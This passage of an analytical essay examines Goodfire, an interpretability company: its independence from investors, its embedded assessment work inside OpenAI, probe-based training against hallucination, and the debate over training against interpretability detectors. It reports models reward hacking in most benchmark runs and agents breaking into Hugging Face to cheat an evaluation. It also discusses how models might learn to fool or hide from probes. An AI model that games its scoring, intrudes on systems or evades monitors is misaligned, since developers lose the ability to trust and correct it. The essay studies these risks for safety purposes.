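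The Information also reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata's argument that neurons are readable is contested, and Goodfire's main products do not depend on it, so Altman's interest suggests that basic research can also make money for a startup's investors by making the whole company more valuable to a buyer. Investors who put up $150 million may have had something like this in mind. But they collect only when they sell their shares, and the buyer who values the research most may be a developer from which the lab is supposed to be independent.

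Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire turned OpenAI down as a buyer because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. "Valuable" could mean that Goodfire would do more good by working with many developers, that its shares would be worth more later, or both. Mowshowitz tells readers to draw their own conclusions about the company's motives. OpenAI is only said to have explored a purchase, so it may never have made a firm offer.

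Still, walking away from a possible $5 billion is better evidence of wanting to be independent than any mission statement, though it doesn't guarantee the same choice next time. Venture capital funds eventually have to return money to their own investors, so they will want a sale or a stock market listing. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, but that doesn't forbid its directors from selling the company.

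Goodfire already had ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, before these talks began. Anthropic invested an undisclosed amount in 2025, and Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Goodfire's 2026 list of investors doesn't name Anthropic, but it ends with "and others". Menlo and Lightspeed, which led Goodfire's first two rounds, have also invested in Anthropic. Some of Goodfire's owners would therefore gain if Anthropic did well against OpenAI, which is awkward for a lab that wants to give a neutral view of both. These ties don't show that Anthropic has any say over Goodfire's research.

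### Working inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that staff from Goodfire and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. The other three, Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, all evaluate AI systems. Depending on the project, assessors can see things like source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies saved during training).

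OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role, which Mowshowitz quotes, differs from what one would expect of an inspection. Goodfire will use its own platform to study the insides of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could publish after OpenAI had redacted confidential information (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

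The other groups' terms are more like those of an audit. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. It has promised two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run.

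Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about money and control. Transluce, a nonprofit, is accepting computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for its six-week project, but no money. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings will go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI's description of the Goodfire project, as Mowshowitz quotes it, doesn't mention a fee, an end date, a promised report or an equivalent right to explain what is missing.

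Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", although he is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in October, made a similar complaint about the whole programme, writing on X that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job." Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

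*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the policy institute GovAI two months before the pilot, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate concerns. None of the pilots meets the first recommendation, since all are time-limited. Apollo and Transluce have at least committed to reports with a defined subject, while Goodfire has promised to publish as it goes, without specifying what or when. Goodfire's arrangement probably provides the weakest public scrutiny of the four, even if it turns out to be the most useful to OpenAI's engineers.

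Goodfire could reasonably say that it was doing what it had always planned. When it raised money in 2025, it said it would speed up its research through "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers". In February 2026, it wrote that it works closely with a few teams building frontier or high-stakes systems. On that view, helping a developer fix a training run is the point of the research, and OpenAI's unreleased models are a better test of it than any openly available model. Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, has also told The Cognitive Revolution that internet rumours of hidden research agendas are false.

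This is a reasonable defence of the project as research, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection. At OpenAI, Goodfire's staff will study OpenAI's models and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. That is close to what an internal team does, and Ho had presented Goodfire as an independent alternative to such teams. They will also be demonstrating Goodfire's commercial platform to a company that could become a large customer or try again to buy Goodfire. Goodfire could feel some pressure to be polite even if OpenAI censored nothing. The best sign of independence would be for Goodfire to publish a finding that embarrasses OpenAI and to say what OpenAI had asked it to leave out.

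## Does the work that sells also make AI safer?

Ho shares Goodfire's premise that customers and safety researchers want the same thing. He told Sequoia Capital that people will want to build AI "safely, powerfully, reliably", and that doing so requires understanding models well enough to fix them.

Customers and safety researchers have overlapping but not identical needs. Customers mostly pay to fix faults they can see, such as invented facts. Safety researchers also worry about faults a model might hide, or that appear only in situations nobody tested. So it matters which kind of fault Goodfire's applied work has addressed so far.

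### Training a model to hallucinate less

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, to make fewer things up. Checking a long answer properly is expensive because a stronger model has to look up each claim on the web, so the researchers ran these checks once and trained probes to imitate the results. Gemma answered questions drawn from a set of about 20,000 on subjects like biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the factual claims in its answers and checked them. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims from Gemma's activations and another to estimate the probability that a claim was hallucinated.

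When that probability was high, Gemma had to choose whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and then write the retraction or correction. Two further probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimated whether the repair had worked. The reward was a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × the probe's estimate

The original Gemma judged legibility and relevance from the text. Reinforcement learning then made highly rewarded repairs more likely. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the repairs, so the model being trained could affect its score only through the words it wrote.

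With the monitor switched on, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but training accounts for only part of this reduction. For each suspect claim, the system generated 32 repairs, chose the best, and inserted it into the answer before the model continued. Of the 58 percentage points, 35 came from the effect of these insertions on the rest of the answer, 13 from the repairs themselves, and 10 from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Without the training, Gemma with the monitor and inserted repairs still produced about 31% fewer hallucinations. A customer could therefore get a good part of the benefit without changing the model's weights.

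The monitor caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of its alarms were correct. Of the hallucinations it caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. This means that about a third of all the model's hallucinations were caught and then corrected or properly retracted. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064.

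They also checked whether the model had become less useful. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't just learned to say less. On nine of ten standard benchmarks its score stayed within a point of the original's, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell by two points. Gemini chose the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the probes could have learned some of its mistakes without the grading catching them. The researchers audited samples by hand to guard against this.

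### Catching models that cheat

Reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting how a task is scored, matters more directly for safety. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) opens with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

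Those rates are very high, partly because Goodfire's description of hacking is broad. It includes copying a memorised solution when told to solve the problem, which is plainly cheating. But it also includes recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model could do while still solving the task honestly.

The researchers looked for an internal sign of hacking using simple synthetic code examples. They averaged the activations on different kinds of example and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that activated this direction strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing network that cheated by hiding information it would need later. The first passage isn't about AI, so the direction seems to represent something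 more general than a quirk of the code examples.

This is good evidence that the models represent cheating as a concept, but weaker evidence for the title's claim that they "know" when they are doing it. The passage about speed tests activated the direction even though the model wasn't cheating, so a probe could also flag a model that only reads about cheating, or considers it and decides against it.

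Goodfire reports that its probes detect hacks that language models miss when reading an agent's written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. The probes also need much less compute, because a probe does a small calculation on activations the agent's model has already computed, while a language model judge has to process the whole transcript, which can run to millions of tokens.

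Whether this is good enough for daily use depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose 1% of runs involve hacking, and a probe catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs it would flag 90 hacks and 495 honest runs, so about 85% of its alarms would be wrong. These numbers are only an illustration, but the same probe would have a much smaller share of wrong alarms on benchmarks where at least half the runs involve hacking.

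Goodfire suggests using the alarms to pause a run, or to find impossible tasks and broken test environments and fix them before training continues. This fits the premise better than the rest of its applied work because developers don't want to pay for training that teaches a model to cheat, which safety researchers also want to prevent. Monitoring training runs is also part of what Goodfire has agreed to do inside OpenAI.

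### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for brain disease, is useful in a different way because it gives biologists something specific to investigate. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with McGrath and Balsam, Goodfire examined a leading model for predicting Alzheimer's diagnoses and found that it relied on the length of cell-free DNA fragments. Cells release these fragments into the blood, mostly when they die. The lengths might reflect the disease, but they might also reflect how a clinic handled its blood samples. Distinguishing these explanations requires new samples as well as closer study of the model.

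This work involves finding out what a model bases its answer on, which safety researchers also need to do. But nobody suspects a DNA model of concealing its reasons, so success with one is weak evidence that the same methods would expose a model that was trying to deceive people.

The work may help safety by improving interpretability methods. McGrath said on the podcast that the model represents fragment length along a nearly continuous curve, which poses the same problem for SAEs as the number helix. He thinks researchers need to work with such structures as a whole if they want to control training. Someone who wants to change how a model treats days of the week shouldn't have to correct Monday and then wait for Tuesday to appear in the data.

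### What intentional design would do

McGrath set out that larger ambition on 5 February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. He wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each piece of training data, and to choose what it learns.

His example is a text that does arithmetic in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire calculates a score for each SAE feature:

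score = average over the text of f × (d · g)

As before, d is the feature's direction and f is its strength. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations is g, and the dot product d · g measures how far this gradient points along the feature's direction. A score far from zero suggests that the text is changing how the model uses that feature. Given the features' labels and written instructions, a language model could then choose to keep the arithmetic features and drop the pirate ones.

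Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the data still rewards talking like a pirate, and the model finds another way to learn it. McGrath therefore wants methods that avoid "fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients). One existing example is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting the scoring is allowed. A model that then exploits the scoring isn't disobeying, so it is less likely to learn to ignore instructions.

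McGrath says Goodfire's current techniques handle fairly simple behaviours. The hallucination experiment, which he presents as an early example, uses a probe to help calculate a reward rather than selecting parts of a gradient. Most of the controversy is about using probes this way.

### Would training ruin the tools?

The objection is older than Goodfire. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). Mowshowitz later named this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique". The day after McGrath's essay appeared, Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether Goodfire was using it.

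The argument assumes that optimising against a detector makes the detector worse. McGrath accepts this for the most direct method, in which gradients flow through the probe into the model. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this is an "extremely bad idea", because the model can easily shift its activations away from what the probe measures. When the probe runs on a frozen copy instead, shifting the trained model's activations doesn't by itself change its score, which depends only on what it wrote. McGrath thinks that in this case it was easier for the model to give up the bad behaviour than to fool the probe.

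In *AI 177 Part 2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the frozen copy was "at least better" but thought Goodfire was still taking a dangerous risk. With enough training, the model could learn to write text that the frozen copy misjudges. A reader replied that this can happen with any system that grades a model's answers. The reader is right, which makes the method much less alarming than the one Yudkowsky described, but not wholly reassuring, because imperfect grading also causes reward hacking.

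The objection also applies to selecting parts of the gradient. Benson wondered whether this was different enough to be safe, and a commenter called JBlack answered that it would be safe only if researchers could correctly interpret every part. Otherwise, the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. The best decompositions still leave out a lot, so this seems a serious problem wherever a missed fault would be dangerous.

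Critics also assume that people will later need the damaged tool as an independent check. Amodei has proposed using interpretability this way, to examine models after training. In his essay, McGrath suggests guiding training with tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, and testing the result with slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. He acknowledges that this is untested and that tools built on shared assumptions could fail together.

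Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends the research along similar lines. He argues that interpretability includes many techniques, that breaking one probe may leave others intact, and that no one has yet shown interpretability works well as a final check. He is more worried about setups that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because these could produce a model that no probe can read. One commenter replied that the important thing is to keep a detector out of training, and that developers tend to assume a method is harmless until someone proves otherwise.

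The two sides disagree partly about how soon these methods will matter. Nanda expected developers to find them too much trouble to add to the largest training runs unless they brought major gains. Another commenter thought adding them would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that putting a probe's score into the reward would be easier than the other methods.

The hallucination experiment is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. After 360 training steps, the reward probes identified successful repairs about equally well from the trained model's activations and from the original's, although Prasad and colleagues made this comparison on only one training run. The probes that detected hallucinations also kept working, but nobody had trained directly against those. The researchers accept that further training might change the result. McGrath said that when the team pushed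 the model too hard, it became incoherent before it fooled the probe, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model stayed coherent when pushed harder. Balsam acknowledged on the podcast that researchers at FAR AI, a safety organisation, did find setups in which models learned to hide the behaviour.

More importantly, the researchers could check the probes' results against web searches. But a developer can't look up whether a model intends to deceive someone. If a deception probe stopped detecting deception after training, the developer would struggle to tell whether the model had stopped being deceptive or the probe could no longer detect it.

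Balsam and McGrath set similar limits. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam said he wouldn't currently recommend using these methods to make a model less deceptive, and that some uses might never be wise. McGrath said nobody should use them on a frontier training run yet. He would first want serious auditing games, in which investigators look for faults that others have planted.

Balsam also gave a commercial reason for Goodfire to be careful with its training methods. The company sells monitors that read a model's activations while it runs, and these would stop working if its training made models unreadable. This is a good argument that selling interpretability can support safety. But the incentive is strongest for the faults that customers pay to monitor, and hidden deception may not be a high priority for them.

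### Will better understanding also speed up AI?

A tool that makes models more reliable can also make them more capable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay hosted by Stanford, defends the field partly by listing discoveries that led to better models. One was the induction head, a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. Its discovery helped researchers design alternatives to the standard architecture. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could read the same list as a warning. In a small example of its own, Goodfire found that removing the weights a model uses for memorisation can improve its performance on some reasoning tasks.

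Intentional design could have a larger effect, since McGrath's essay predicts that it will let models learn from fewer examples and make better use of computing power. McGrath says Goodfire isn't trying to build self-improving superintelligence. It wants to learn from specialised scientific models and, because others already seem to be racing ahead, to speed up work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). Those aims limit what Goodfire builds, but a more efficient training method would also help the companies in the race.

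Nanda guesses that using a model's internals purely to improve its abilities, such as writing tidier code, would damage later safety checks much less than using them to make the model safe. If he is right, it could be safer to try these methods on a customer's request for better code than on a safety team's attempt to remove deception, even though the coding work also makes the model more capable.

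Goodfire's published safety policy for Ember deals with misuse. Before the December 2024 release, the company removed features linked to harmful content and malicious behaviour, and it filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. These precautions are sensible, but they don't address the risks of training on interpretability signals or speeding up AI progress.

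McGrath discusses both in his 2026 essay and interview. He added on the podcast that Goodfire doesn't publish everything straight away, partly for commercial reasons and partly because a promising method might turn out to be dangerous after others have copied it. Goodfire did publish the full recipe for the hallucination work, but outsiders can't yet test whether models trained with its private methods are still readable.
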